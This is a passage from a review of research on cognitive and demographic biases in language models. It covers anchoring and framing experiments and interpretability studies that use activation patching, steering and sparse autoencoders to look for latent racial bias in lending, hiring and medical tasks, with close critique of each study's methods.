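Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models for 30 biases. The average score was 0.39 for anchoring and 0.41 for framing, in which an answer changes when the same facts are presented as gains instead of losses. Anchoring scores ranged from −0.05 for WizardLM-2 7B to 0.67 for Claude 3 Haiku, and neither a model's size nor its general ability clearly predicted how biased it was. On two of the biases, the models leaned strongly in the opposite direction, for example tending to prefer change where people tend to prefer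 the status quo.

*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey by number of responses, but it has no control condition. It collected over 2.8 million responses from 45 models to 220 scenarios covering eight biases, and measured the share of answers that matched the bias. This share ranged from 17.8% for o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5 0.5B. A model that chose at random between two options would give the biased answer half the time, so the figures for the weakest models may reflect random choice more than bias.

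In the Qwen2.5 family, the share of biased answers fell from 57.3% at 0.5 billion parameters to 38.9% at 7 billion and 30.6% at 32 billion, then stayed at 30.6% at 72 billion. More detailed prompts reduced availability bias (judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind) from 28% of answers to 13%. But overattribution (blaming behaviour on character instead of circumstances) rose from 33% to 48% between the first and third levels of detail, although the paper's abstract gives the largest increase as only 8.8%.

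*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models under paired conditions and then added instructions against bias, such as telling the model to rely only on objective facts.

| Type of bias | Measure | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | Change after instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement, such as anchoring | Shift in answer after the trigger, points | −4.3 | −7.7 | −2.7 | Accuracy −4.4% |
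| Form of the information | Choices that depend on order | 30% | 56% | 66% | Accuracy −1.1% |
| Social stereotypes | Correct "cannot be determined" | 91% | 90% | 83% | Accuracy +5.9% |
| Survey responses | First option chosen (chance is 37%) | 79% | 77% | 78% | Position independence +40.5% |

The instructions greatly reduced the preference for the first option but made the judgement biases slightly worse. For judgement biases, however, an answer counts as "accurate" if it matches the model's own control answer. Any extra text might change the answer, so part of the 4.4% drop in accuracy may come from ordinary sensitivity to the prompt. The result is still good evidence that a general warning does not protect a model against anchoring.

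### Longer reasoning

Psychologists often attribute these biases to fast, intuitive thinking that slower reasoning can correct. Kraishan tested whether the same holds for models, using five items for each of six biases. Seven models from four families answered each version ten times per setting, with reasoning limited to 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens where the model allowed it.

The limits often did not control how much a model reasoned. Claude Haiku 4.5 used more tokens as the limit rose, but only 620 on average at the highest setting. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every limit above zero, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit. Kraishan therefore compared bias with the number of tokens each model actually used.

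More reasoning did not reliably reduce the size of the bias in any model. The reasoning models had absolute bias scores of around 0.3, on average 0.031 higher than those of their non-reasoning counterparts (95% confidence interval −0.010 to 0.074), so any general benefit on these items is likely to be small. The cleanest evidence comes from Claude Haiku 4.5, which Kraishan could run with and without reasoning. Its bias stayed flat between zero and about 800 tokens. No model averaged more than about 3,400 tokens on any item, so the study cannot show whether much longer reasoning would change the bias.

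| Bias | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.163 | 0.111 to 0.215 |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to 0.005 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to 0.031 |

Only the anchoring effect went in the same direction as in humans. Asking the models to repeat every number in the prompt before answering reduced the effect on all five items, but only by an average of 0.015, about a tenth of its size.

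The negative framing score is puzzling, because Malberg and colleagues found a clearly positive one with items from the same collection. Kraishan suggests that newer training may have pushed models past neutrality, and argues that a chance selection of items would not make all seven models agree. But all seven answered the same five framing items, so unusual items could affect them all in the same way. A difference in how the two studies applied the collection's sign and scale-reversal settings could also explain the negative score. Running Kraishan's code on an older open-weight model from the first survey, such as Llama 3.1 70B, would help distinguish between these explanations.

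Other evidence on reasoning is mixed. In Knipper and colleagues' survey, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning gave biased answers to 14% of framing questions, compared with 40% for Qwen2.5 32B, but the two models were almost equal on anchoring. Apsel and Jones's results on stereotypes suggested that reasoning helps when a model can recognize a rule to apply, and an ordinary number in a prompt may not signal that a rule is needed.

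### Anchoring in answers and probabilities

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, measured anchoring on factual questions, with anchors 1.5 times higher and 1.5 times lower than the true answer. The anchoring index is

(ln high-anchor estimate − ln low-anchor estimate) / (ln high anchor − ln low anchor).

If a river is 600 km long, the anchors are 900 and 400. A model that answers 700 after the high anchor and 500 after the low one has an index of ln(1.4) / ln(2.25), or 0.41. An index of 0 means the anchor has no effect, and 1 means the estimates move in full proportion to it.

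When the prompt described the anchors as the output of an unrelated random-number generator, Qwen3 8B had an index of 0.95 and GPT-OSS-120B had an index of 0.04. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, Qwen's index fell to 0.34 and GPT-OSS-120B's rose to 0.20.

An anchor's pull also shows in answer probabilities. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, tested six small open-weight models, including GPT-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B, on questions such as the percentage of Asian countries in the United Nations. For each prompt, Valencia-Clavijo computed the log-probability of every answer from "0%" to "100%", adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. After rescaling the 101 probabilities to add up to 1, the average answer is

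expected answer = sum of (percentage × its probability).

The effect of the anchor is the expected answer after an anchor of 65 minus the expected answer after an anchor of 10. The median effect across the six models was 7.2 points, or 13% of the distance between the anchors. The 20-point shift in the original human experiment was 36% of that distance, though it came from a single question.

Valencia-Clavijo also removed every combination of parts from the prompt to measure how much the anchor contributed to each answer's log-probability. In GPT-Neo 125M, high anchors usually raised the expected answer but contributed less than low anchors. Both results can hold because the contribution is an average over all 101 answers, so it measures whether the anchor makes percentages more likely in general, not whether it favours high ones.

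### Locating anchoring inside a model

In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions to find which parts of a model carry the anchoring effect. Each question has nine options, including the correct answer, a low anchor and a high anchor (27, 15 and 49 days in one question). The anchored prompt opens with a sentence about a slot machine showing the low or high anchor, and the control prompt replaces that number with a string of Xs of the same token length.

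The researchers needed a single number to trace through the model, so they used

m = logit of the correct option − logit of the anchor option.

If m is 2.0 in the control run and 0.7 in the anchored run, the anchor has cut the correct option's lead by 1.3. On average, m fell in all four models: Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and the instruction-tuned version of each. The rank correlation between the fall in m and the shift in the model's expected answer reached 0.75 for the Llama base model with high anchors, but was only 0.18 for its instruction-tuned version. For that version, tracing m reveals little about why high anchors move some answers more than others.

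A direct way to locate the effect is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another and measures how the output changes. Patching every connection separately would take too long, so the researchers used an approximation:

1. They ran the control and anchored prompts and recorded the output of every component. The components are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which transform each token's vector separately.
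2. For each connection between two components, they multiplied the difference between the two runs by the gradient of m, which measures how strongly a small change there would affect m. They averaged the gradient over several steps between the two prompts.
3. They ranked the connections by the size of this product and kept the top ones, such as the top 5%.
4. They ran the control prompt again, leaving the selected connections unchanged and replacing everything else with activations from the anchored run.
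5. They calculated how much of the gap in m the selected connections preserved.

In the example, if m is 1.6 in step 4, the selected connections preserve (1.6 − 0.7) / (2.0 − 0.7), or 69% of the gap. The table shows the results for the top 5% of connections. The last two columns show the results when the base model uses the instruction-tuned model's ranking and vice versa.

| Model | Low anchor | High anchor | Low anchor, other version's ranking | High anchor, other version's ranking |
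|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 100% | 29% | 110% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 89% | 107% | 186% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 86% | 41% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 41% | 86% | 17% | 57% |

In seven of the eight main tests, the top 5% of connections preserved at least two-thirds of the gap. Random selections of the same size preserved almost nothing, so the method does find connections that matter. The most important ones lie in the middle and later layers of Qwen but in earlier layers of Llama. These results are far from a complete explanation, because 5% is tens of thousands of connections by a rough count, and the ranking doesn't show what they compute.

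Low and high anchors share about two-thirds of their top connections, and Owusu and colleagues conclude that the rankings transfer well between them. But their averages count every result above 100% as 100%, so a large overshoot is treated as a faithful reproduction. For example, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct preserved 174% of the low-anchor gap with the high-anchor ranking.

Huang and colleagues trained probes to recognize biased states from a model's activations. Their first probes were over 99% accurate because they had learned to detect the debiasing instruction. The researchers then used similar instructions in both conditions, one encouraging the bias and the other discouraging it. They subtracted the difference between the two conditions from the model's activations, a technique called steering, which reduced biased answers by 26% to 32%. But steering with random directions worked almost as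 well. The learned directions reduced bias by only 1.6% more, so most of the reduction did not depend on finding the direction for a particular bias.

### Risk attitudes outside finance

Risk attitudes are not errors in themselves, but they can also change between tests, as they did when Buchanan and Foster changed the layout of their portfolio questions. Two studies from July 2026 looked for stable risk attitudes in other tasks.

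*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested six models and 100 people on tasks in drone navigation, medical triage and investment. Participants first rated the risk and then chose an action on a five-point scale from cautious to aggressive. The separate risk rating helps distinguish a model that misjudges danger from one that accepts it. Five models kept the same order of caution in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the most aggressive with drones and the most cautious in the other two tasks.

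Leaving out Grok 4 after seeing the results makes the agreement look better, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. If all the rankings were random, the probability that some five models would appear in the same order on all three tasks would be at most 6/14,400, or about 0.04%. The order did change between tasks when models were ranked by how strongly they reacted to rising risk.

In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play poker. When each model played against copies of itself, GPT-5.4 voluntarily entered about 45% of hands, while the three most cautious models entered 18% to 23%. Four models played much the same way against mixed opponents, but GPT-5.4 became more aggressive and Gemini 3.1 Pro more cautious. When the stakes rose, Claude Sonnet 4.6 entered far fewer hands and Gemini barely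 changed.

Both studies found that models differ consistently within a task and respond differently to rising risk. Only Sun and colleagues tested consistency across tasks, so the poker results neither confirm nor contradict their cross-task results. Poker also mixes risk attitude with skill. A model may enter too many hands because it overrates its cards.

### Memorized test items

A model trained on descriptions of a famous experiment could reproduce the human bias because it has learned the published results, or avoid the bias because it recognizes the experiment. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found that models could recall the items in four well-known psychological questionnaires, interpret the scoring and adjust their answers to reach a target score.

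Rewording an item helps if the model has memorized the exact text. But *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), which tested knowledge questions, warns that only new material can reveal memorization that doesn't depend on exact wording. Valencia-Clavijo left the African countries question out of the totals and used new questions and other anchor pairs, though all the questions were still about the United Nations. Jhang wrote 20 of the 50 anchoring questions in the main test from scratch.

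Jhang also ran a pilot to check whether models could already recall the answers, since a model that can recall a river's length can answer without relying on the anchor. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash could recall too many answers, so Jhang did not use their anchoring results to test the study's hypotheses. Low anchoring on factual questions may therefore be weak evidence of how such models make estimates when there is no answer to recall.

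Tests for memorization need controls too. In *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), a study of geographic bias, GPT-6 Luna had to pick the original description of a place from four versions. It gave the original the highest probability 47.2% of the time, well above the 25% expected by chance. But the figure was also 47.2% for descriptions that had never appeared in print, so the model was reacting to style. Unpublished psychology items would provide the same control.

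### Changes of wording

Small changes in format can make a bias appear or disappear. Owusu and colleagues varied the number of answer options and measured the share of questions on which both anchors pulled the answer in the expected direction. For Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the share was 2% with two options and 66% with nine. For the Llama base model, it was 87% with two and 85% with nine. Researchers who tested only two options might have concluded that Qwen was immune to anchoring.

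Jhang found a similar contrast with base rates, meaning how common a condition is before any test result. Qwen3 8B made almost no errors when the prompt set out the numbers clearly, but its answers were off by an average of 30 percentage points when the prompt put them in a story. The story version was a small pilot with four problems per experimental condition, run through a different service, so wording may not explain the whole difference.

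The usual safeguard is to use many scenarios and vary their format. Malberg and colleagues wrote tests for 200 management situations and reversed the order of the options in a random half. Repeating the same items does not make up for having few of them. Kraishan made 12,350 calls but used five items per bias, so the estimate for loss aversion ranges from almost total reversal to a slight effect in the human direction.

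### When human labels don't fit

Calling a model's behaviour "loss aversion" suggests that the model makes the same mistake as people, and for the same reason. Some tests don't establish that there is a mistake. Knipper and colleagues offer a choice between 100 coins for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. They count taking the 100 coins as biased because the gamble is worth 150 on average, but ordinary risk aversion can justify the same choice. In another of their examples, one person wears overalls and the other dress clothes, and the model has to say which is the therapist and which is the electrician. They treat the two answers as equally likely, although clothes are evidence about someone's job.

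Kraishan's negative score for loss aversion has a similar problem. A model that maximized average winnings would also score negative, and calling it "reversed" makes consistent behaviour sound like an error. The anchoring item about the marketing budget is ambiguous too, since a manager might reasonably take a question about 87% as a hint about what is normal.

One remedy is to vary whether the added information deserves any weight. Jhang presented the same anchors once as random numbers and once as figures from a reliable source, and tested status quo bias in a similar way. Prompts about everyday choices either described one option as the current state or the default and explained that it had been picked at random, or reported that an independent adviser had recommended it. The advice had a large effect, as it should, but the random labels had no confirmed effect in any model.

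## Comparing internal representations when outputs look fair

The anchoring studies used steering and activation patching to trace a bias that was visible in the models' answers. Researchers can use the same techniques to search for latent bias in models whose answers look fair. Three studies examined the internals of models that seem fair on at least some tests, and all three conclude that testing outputs alone misses something important. Their measurements of internal differences are fairly clear, but it is much less clear whether the models use those differences in ordinary decisions.

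### Measuring a difference and testing its effect

Suppose a researcher has N matched pairs of loan applications, each with one typically Black and one typically White name. Let h_B and h_W be the activations for the two versions at one layer, usually at the last token of the prompt. The mean difference is

μ = (1/N) × sum over all pairs of (h_B − h_W).

If an activation had only two numbers, and two pairs had differences of (0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1), the mean difference μ would be (0.2, 0). Averaging tends to cancel effects specific to one name and leave what the names in each group share. Different names are different tokens, so a non-zero μ is expected. It shows that the model's internal state depends on the name, but not that later layers use the difference.

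Steering tests for an effect by adding a multiple of μ to the activation during a run:

h_new = h + α × μ.

With α = 1, the researcher shifts the activations for a White-named application by the average difference between the groups. A negative α shifts those for a Black-named application in the opposite direction. Everything else stays the same, so if the decision changes, the added vector caused it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability research, therefore treats steering as a causal test as well as a way to control a model. But a large α can create activations that no real application would produce.

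Activation patching avoids that choice by copying in a value from a real run:

h_new = h from the other version of the application.

If m is the approval logit minus the denial logit, the effect of the patch is m after patching minus m before. Suppose m falls from 1.5 to 1.1 when the Black-named version's activation replaces the White-named version's. Then the difference that the name produces in the activation at that layer and token lowers m by 0.4. A patch that leaves m unchanged is harder to interpret, because information about the name could still reach the answer through other tokens or layers.

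### Equal approval rates in mortgage decisions

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) applied the first two techniques to mortgage lending. They tested the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 matched pairs of applications listing a credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county. The applicants' names came from lists of 15 typically Black and 15 typically White names. The model had to answer "A" to approve or "B" to deny, and the software blocked every other token.

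Gemma approved 27.27% of applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The name changed the decision in only 22 pairs, 12 in favour of the White name and 10 in favour of the Black one (p = 0.83 on McNemar's test). These counts give a 95% confidence interval of about −0.5 to 0.7 percentage points for the gap in approval rates. The logit gap between the two answers didn't differ detectably by race either. Gemma did respond to credit scores, so it wasn't ignoring the applications.

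The length of μ grew from close to 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret this as a racial signal that the model amplifies, learns to ignore and finally suppresses. Their figures suggest a less dramatic reading of the growth, because μ grew roughly in step with the activations as a whole between layer 24, where its growth starts, and layer 46, where it peaks. It was about 1% of the size of the activations at both layers.

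The final drop may also be just an effect of rescaling. The transformers package, which the study used, normally rescales the last layer's activation before returning it, so the vector could become much shorter even if the model suppressed nothing.

The researchers ran the steering tests on 100 pairs of applications. Gemma had approved 32 of the applications with White names and 31 of those with Black names. They added μ at different layers with multipliers from 5 to 40. At layers 18 to 24, a multiplier of 40 turned nearly all 32 White-named approvals into denials. Steering Black-named approvals towards the White average changed few decisions, and neither direction turned many denials into approvals.

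The reverse vector, −μ, is a useful control because it has the same length as μ. Adding it left most approvals in place, so the denials can't come merely from adding a large vector. The effect could still involve position bias, because "B" always meant denial.

The asymmetry changed in other models. In Qwen2.5 14B, steering worked best on the decisions for Black-named applicants, and in later layers than in Gemma. In Llama 3.1 8B, it produced no reliable reversals. At the layers where steering had an effect, "A" and "B" together received less than half of the probability, so the model was no longer answering the question properly. Tripathy and Buckmann think the model's size may explain this. The Llama result shows that blocking every token except "A" and "B" is risky, because it forces even a badly disrupted model to give a decision.

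### Were the comparison vectors the same size?

Tripathy and Buckmann ran two further tests to check whether the growing difference between the groups was only computational noise. In the first, they took μ from layers 40 to 46, where steering had little effect, and added it at layer 24. At a multiplier of 10, the vector from layer 46 reversed every approval in the White-named group, which they take as evidence that the difference in the late layers still carries information relevant to the decision.

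In the second, they made placebo vectors from pairs of names from the same racial group. These vectors were much shorter than the main one and reversed far fewer approvals. The researchers conclude that ordinary differences between names can't explain the main result.

Both tests compared vectors at the same multiplier without matching their lengths, so a longer vector gave a stronger push. The layer 46 vector has a length of about 1,200, so a multiplier of 10 adds a vector of length about 12,000. The layer 24 vector is much shorter because the difference has only begun to grow there. The layer 46 vector's greater effect could therefore come from its length.

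The placebo test has the opposite problem. If a placebo vector were a fifth as long as the main one, adding it with a multiplier of 40 would change the activations only as much as adding the main vector with a multiplier of 8. The placebo vector might be short because of how it was built. If both sides of the placebo pairs used the same 15 names, the effects of individual names would largely cancel in the average. Rescaling every vector to the same length before adding it would have shown how much of the effect depends on direction.

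The researchers also showed that an adversary could make Gemma discriminate by rewriting its instructions or by retraining a tiny part of it.

### Searching for a race feature

Steering with μ doesn't reveal what the vector stands for. It may combine race with social class, age or anything else that distinguishes the two lists of names. Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to break an activation into more interpretable parts. An SAE is a small network that rewrites each activation h as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary:

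z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), and h ≈ W₂z + b₂.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z measures how active one feature is, and the matching column of W₂ is that feature's direction in the model. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes activity in z, so most entries are zero for any given text. Researchers then label a feature by reading the passages where it is most active.

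Tripathy and Buckmann used SAEs with about 16,000 features at four of Gemma's layers. They estimated how much each feature's activity depended on the race associated with the name, controlling for the financial details. None of the features that differed most had a recognizable connection to race. Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that information about race may be spread over many features, or that the SAEs may have been too small to isolate it.

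SAEs of the same width did find such a feature in older Gemma models. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) analysed hospital discharge notes with Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Although only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race, a single feature in each model helped to distinguish Black from White patients, with scores of 0.63 and 0.72 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

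Size alone is therefore unlikely to explain the mortgage result, although the models and texts differ. Where each study measured the features may also matter. Ahsan and Wallace took each feature's highest value anywhere in a note, whereas the mortgage study measured its race difference at the last token, so it could have missed features that were active on a name but inactive by the end of the prompt.

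Ahsan and Wallace then increased the feature while the model judged whether a patient might become belligerent. The share of "Yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Increasing a feature for White patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. None of the models' written explanations gave race as a reason, so in this case the internal test revealed an influence that the explanations left out.

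But the "Black" feature was also active on words about cocaine, prison and gunshot wounds, so increasing it may have raised the predicted risk directly through those associations as well as through race. The association between race and these topics is itself worrying, but the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from changing the patient's race alone.

### An internal estimate of expertise

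Instead of looking for race itself, Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for a model's estimate of a person's competence and tested whether it varied by group. They wrote one set of sentences in which a user sounds experienced and another in which the user sounds like a beginner. The expertise vector e is the mean activation for the first set minus the mean for the second. A prompt's expertise score measures how far its activation h lies in that direction:

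E = (h · e) / length of e.

If e were (3, 4), with length 5, an activation of (2, 1) would score (6 + 4) / 5 = 2.

The study used instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. The main test had 100 questions from each of 20 occupations, followed by a statement such as "I'm a woman". For each answer, the researchers also calculated a reading level from sentence length, syllables and the share of difficult words. They expected a model to write more complex answers for a user it represented as an expert.

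Some checks support this interpretation. The score was higher for adults than for children, and for users who named an occupation relevant to the question. Steering towards expertise also raised the reading level of the answers. The researchers then gave the models 111 résumés with names that varied by race and gender, and had them decide whether to hire the candidates for a job in information technology.

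| Share of candidates hired | Steered towards expertise | Unsteered | Steered away from expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 74.6% | 49.6% | 24.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78.4% | 78.4% | 52.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.9% | 95.3% | 41.2% |

The researchers produced these large effects by adding or subtracting five to ten times the vector e, which is already the full difference between the expert and beginner sentences. They report no comparison with random vectors of the same size.

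The evidence on demographic groups is weaker. According to the main text, Gemma 2 2B gave higher expertise scores to users who said they were White or Black than to those who said they were Hispanic or Asian. Gemma 2 9B gave high scores to users who were Black, Hispanic or on a low income. Because reading levels barely changed with race or gender, Fuentes and Mueller interpret the score differences as bias that behavioural tests miss. But in the caption of the figure with these results, they report no significant differences by gender or race.

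The same mismatch appears in the hiring task. The main text concludes that internal signals differ between groups although hiring rates do not, but the appendix reports no significant group differences in either. For Gemma 2 2B, the average expertise score ranged only from 34.91 to 35.07 across the four combinations of race and gender. Even hired and rejected candidates had similar average scores, at 35.07 and 34.84.

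Bias is clearer for income and was already visible in the outputs, since users who described themselves as "low income" or "high income" received answers at different reading levels. Fuentes and Mueller also write that stating an occupation reduces the differences between groups, but according to their caption, it often increased them in Gemma 2 9B. Some differences within particular occupations may well be real, but the study gives little statistical support for its broader claim that race and gender affect these models' internal estimates of competence without affecting their outputs.

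### When a model treats "black" as a colour

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe nearly the reverse of latent bias. They argue that alignment (here, instruction tuning) can stop a model from representing race when it should, so its safeguards never activate.

Alignment reduced Llama 3 70B's stereotyped answers on a direct test but increased them on an indirect one. In the direct test, the researchers asked the model whether it agreed with stereotyped pairings of "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". Alignment reduced agreement from 49.6% to 8.1%. In the indirect test, they asked the model to make the pairings itself. Alignment raised the share of stereotyped pairings from 64.1% to 91.4%, where random pairing would give 50%. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced "black" and "white", the aligned model made the stereotyped pairing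 38.5% of the time.

To find out how a model represented the two words, Sun and colleagues used activation patching in the smaller Llama 3 8B:

1. They ran the word-pairing prompt and saved the activations for "black" and "white" at each layer.
2. They gave the model a second prompt, which asked whether a placeholder word referred to race or color.
3. They replaced the placeholder's activation with a saved one and measured how the probabilities of "race" and "color" changed.
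4. They averaged the changes over layers and calculated

race-blind score = change in p(color) − change in p(race).

If patching raises the probability of "color" by 0.15 and lowers that of "race" by 0.04, the score is 0.19. A positive score means the saved activation carries more of the colour meaning.

| Words in the pairing prompt | Aligned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| "black" and "white" | 0.188 | −0.022 |
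| The same words, with a note that they are colours | 0.189 | −0.022 |
| Racially associated names | −0.345 | −0.038 |

The aligned model's representations of "black" and "white" closely matched its representations of unambiguous colour words. The base model's scores are harder to interpret because they were near zero even for names, which clearly suggest race. The test may therefore detect little of either meaning, race or colour, in the base model, so it is only weak evidence that the base model represented race more strongly than the aligned model did.

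The researchers next tried to restore the racial meaning by taking the activations for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserting them into the pairing prompts. Stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, and inserting them in the early layers worked best. Retraining the model on 431 examples that treat ambiguous uses of the two words as references to race lowered the rate to 42.4%.

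Both results fit the theory but have other possible explanations. Any disruption that made the pairings more random would move them towards 50%, and the researchers didn't test activations from an unrelated phrase such as "Paint: black and white". Many of the retraining examples may also have taught the model more than how to recognize race. In the example the study gives, the answer describes racial disparities in the workplace, so the model could also have learned to speak carefully about race.

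A larger problem is that the main internal analysis uses Llama 3 8B, whose direct answers didn't look fair. According to a footnote, it gave biased answers to 61.1% of the direct questions, compared with 8.1% for the 70B model. Sun and colleagues also tested the 70B model by having it describe its own activations in words. On the indirect prompts, the aligned version produced 74% fewer descriptions related to race than the base version. This result supports their account in the model where the gap between direct and indirect answers was large, but it doesn't show that the missing representation of race kept a safeguard from activating.

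Sun and colleagues count an association as biased if people could reasonably understand it as racial, regardless of which meaning the model represents. This standard is sensible for judging text that people will read. But as in the earlier word-association tests, pairings with the colour black are weak evidence of how a model treats Black people.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) reports that alignment strengthened demographic effects on hiring decisions. Alignment shifted the internal representation of disability towards lower odds of being hired, and the representations of race and gender towards higher odds.

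### Information a model could use and information it does use

The mortgage and expertise studies both treat the information in a vector as relevant to how the model decides if adding that vector changes its decisions. Steering shows that the rest of the network can respond to the vector, but it doesn't show that the much smaller difference present without steering affects ordinary decisions.

In the expertise study, Llama 3 8B shows that subtracting a vector can strongly affect a model's decisions even when the vector doesn't explain the decisions it normally makes. Subtracting the expertise vector cut the model's hiring rate from 95.3% to 41.2%. Yet in normal operation, the candidates it rejected had slightly higher expertise scores than those it hired. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that this model relied more on qualities such as adaptability and teamwork.

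In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested the inference directly. They used one Qwen and one Llama model on simple language tasks, such as translating English words into Spanish. One prompt contained ten correct examples, and a second shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer taught the task. They built a steering vector from correct prompts and added it while the model processed the shuffled prompt. They measured how much this increased the correct answer's lead, as a percentage of the increase from patching in the correct prompt's activations at the chosen layer and every later layer.

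| Change at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patched in from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Steering vector, shrunk to the natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Steering vector at full strength | 54.4% | 82.4% |
| Other vectors of the same full length | 17.5% to 66.5% | −31.6% to 8.5% |

The full-strength vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Scaled down to natural size, they had almost no effect. Llama responded mainly to the intended vector, but in Qwen three of the four comparison vectors worked better than the intended one. Only the random vector was clearly weaker, so outperforming a random vector isn't enough to show that a direction is specific.

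The same concern applies to the mortgage vectors. Matched applications differ on average by exactly one μ along the direction of μ, so the multipliers of 5 to 40 are 5 to 40 times the natural difference. At layer 24, the largest multiplier adds a vector about 40% as large as the activation. If the effect were proportional to the multiplier, a vector that needed a multiplier of 40 to overturn a lead of 2 logits would shift that lead by only 0.05 logits at a multiplier of 1. Tripathy and Buckmann didn't test a multiplier of 1, but they found no detectable racial difference in the logits on unsteered applications.

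Intervening on a network's internal representations can give misleading results even when the change is of natural size. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) constructs a tiny network with three internal units that classifies an input as A if any unit is active and as B otherwise. It then adds the mean difference between the classes to inputs from class B, with a multiplier of 1.

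| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, example 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, example 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, example 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, example 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, example 1, steered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, example 2, steered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Steering reverses both B decisions. In the first example, however, the reversal works through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input, so it provides no evidence about how the network normally recognizes A.

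Grant and colleagues found that common interventions on real models, including mean differences and SAEs, produce activations outside the natural range. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes SAE-based edits that gave between 44.7% and 100% of activations an unusual length. This doesn't by itself invalidate an experiment, because the change can be harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. One way to reduce the problem is to steer along a path through activations that the model naturally produces, as *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) does.

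Mean differences can also identify information that a model uses. Shih and colleagues trained language models to track a state through a series of moves. They then shifted the stored state by the mean difference between two values, without changing the visible text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after similar edits in random directions. Changing the next move changed the result accordingly, so the model was working from the edited state, not just being pushed towards one answer.

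A comparable test for mortgages would start with patches between matched applications. Patching everything would reproduce the other application's run, which in Gemma nearly always ends in the same decision. Patching one component at a time could reveal effects that cancel, such as one part of the model lowering the approval logit by 0.3 for Black names and a later part raising it by 0.3. That would be good evidence for Tripathy and Buckmann's account of suppression. Removing the race direction would test whether the decision depends on it. Steering with another mean difference of the same length, such as one between two counties, would test whether the effect is specific to race.

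### Is latent bias a harm?

The main argument for treating latent bias as a problem is that it might affect decisions later. A model that treats groups equally might stop doing so if a lender changes the prompt, retrains the model on its own records or connects it to other software. Tripathy and Buckmann therefore want auditors to examine internal representations as well as decisions. Fuentes and Mueller make a similar argument and hope that monitoring a model's activations could catch a bias before it reaches the output. They also define bias to include any influence of gender, race or income on a model's internal estimate of competence, so by their definition a model can be biased even if no decision changes.

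The opposing view is that treatment is unfair only if someone is treated worse. A difference in activations may reflect only ordinary language use, such as the choice of pronouns. Tripathy and Buckmann acknowledge that demographic information may have legitimate uses, such as personalization, and leave open whether removing it would be desirable. In medicine, Ahsan and Wallace argue against forcing predictions to be equal across races, because a model might then ignore clinically relevant facts about a patient that are associated with race.

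The two views conflict less if latent bias is treated as a possible risk factor for unfair decisions, though whether it predicts them is still an open question. Showing that an adversary can retrain a model to discriminate doesn't answer it, since almost any model that can tell the names apart could learn to do so. A better test would measure the internal differences in many open-weight models, make the same ordinary changes to each one's prompt or training, and check whether the models with larger differences develop larger gaps in approval. Tripathy and Buckmann propose a similar comparison using adversarial attacks. Without such evidence, a large internal difference is a good reason to test a model's decisions under more conditions, but it doesn't show that any applicant has been treated unfairly.

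## Removing race and gender information from a model's computation

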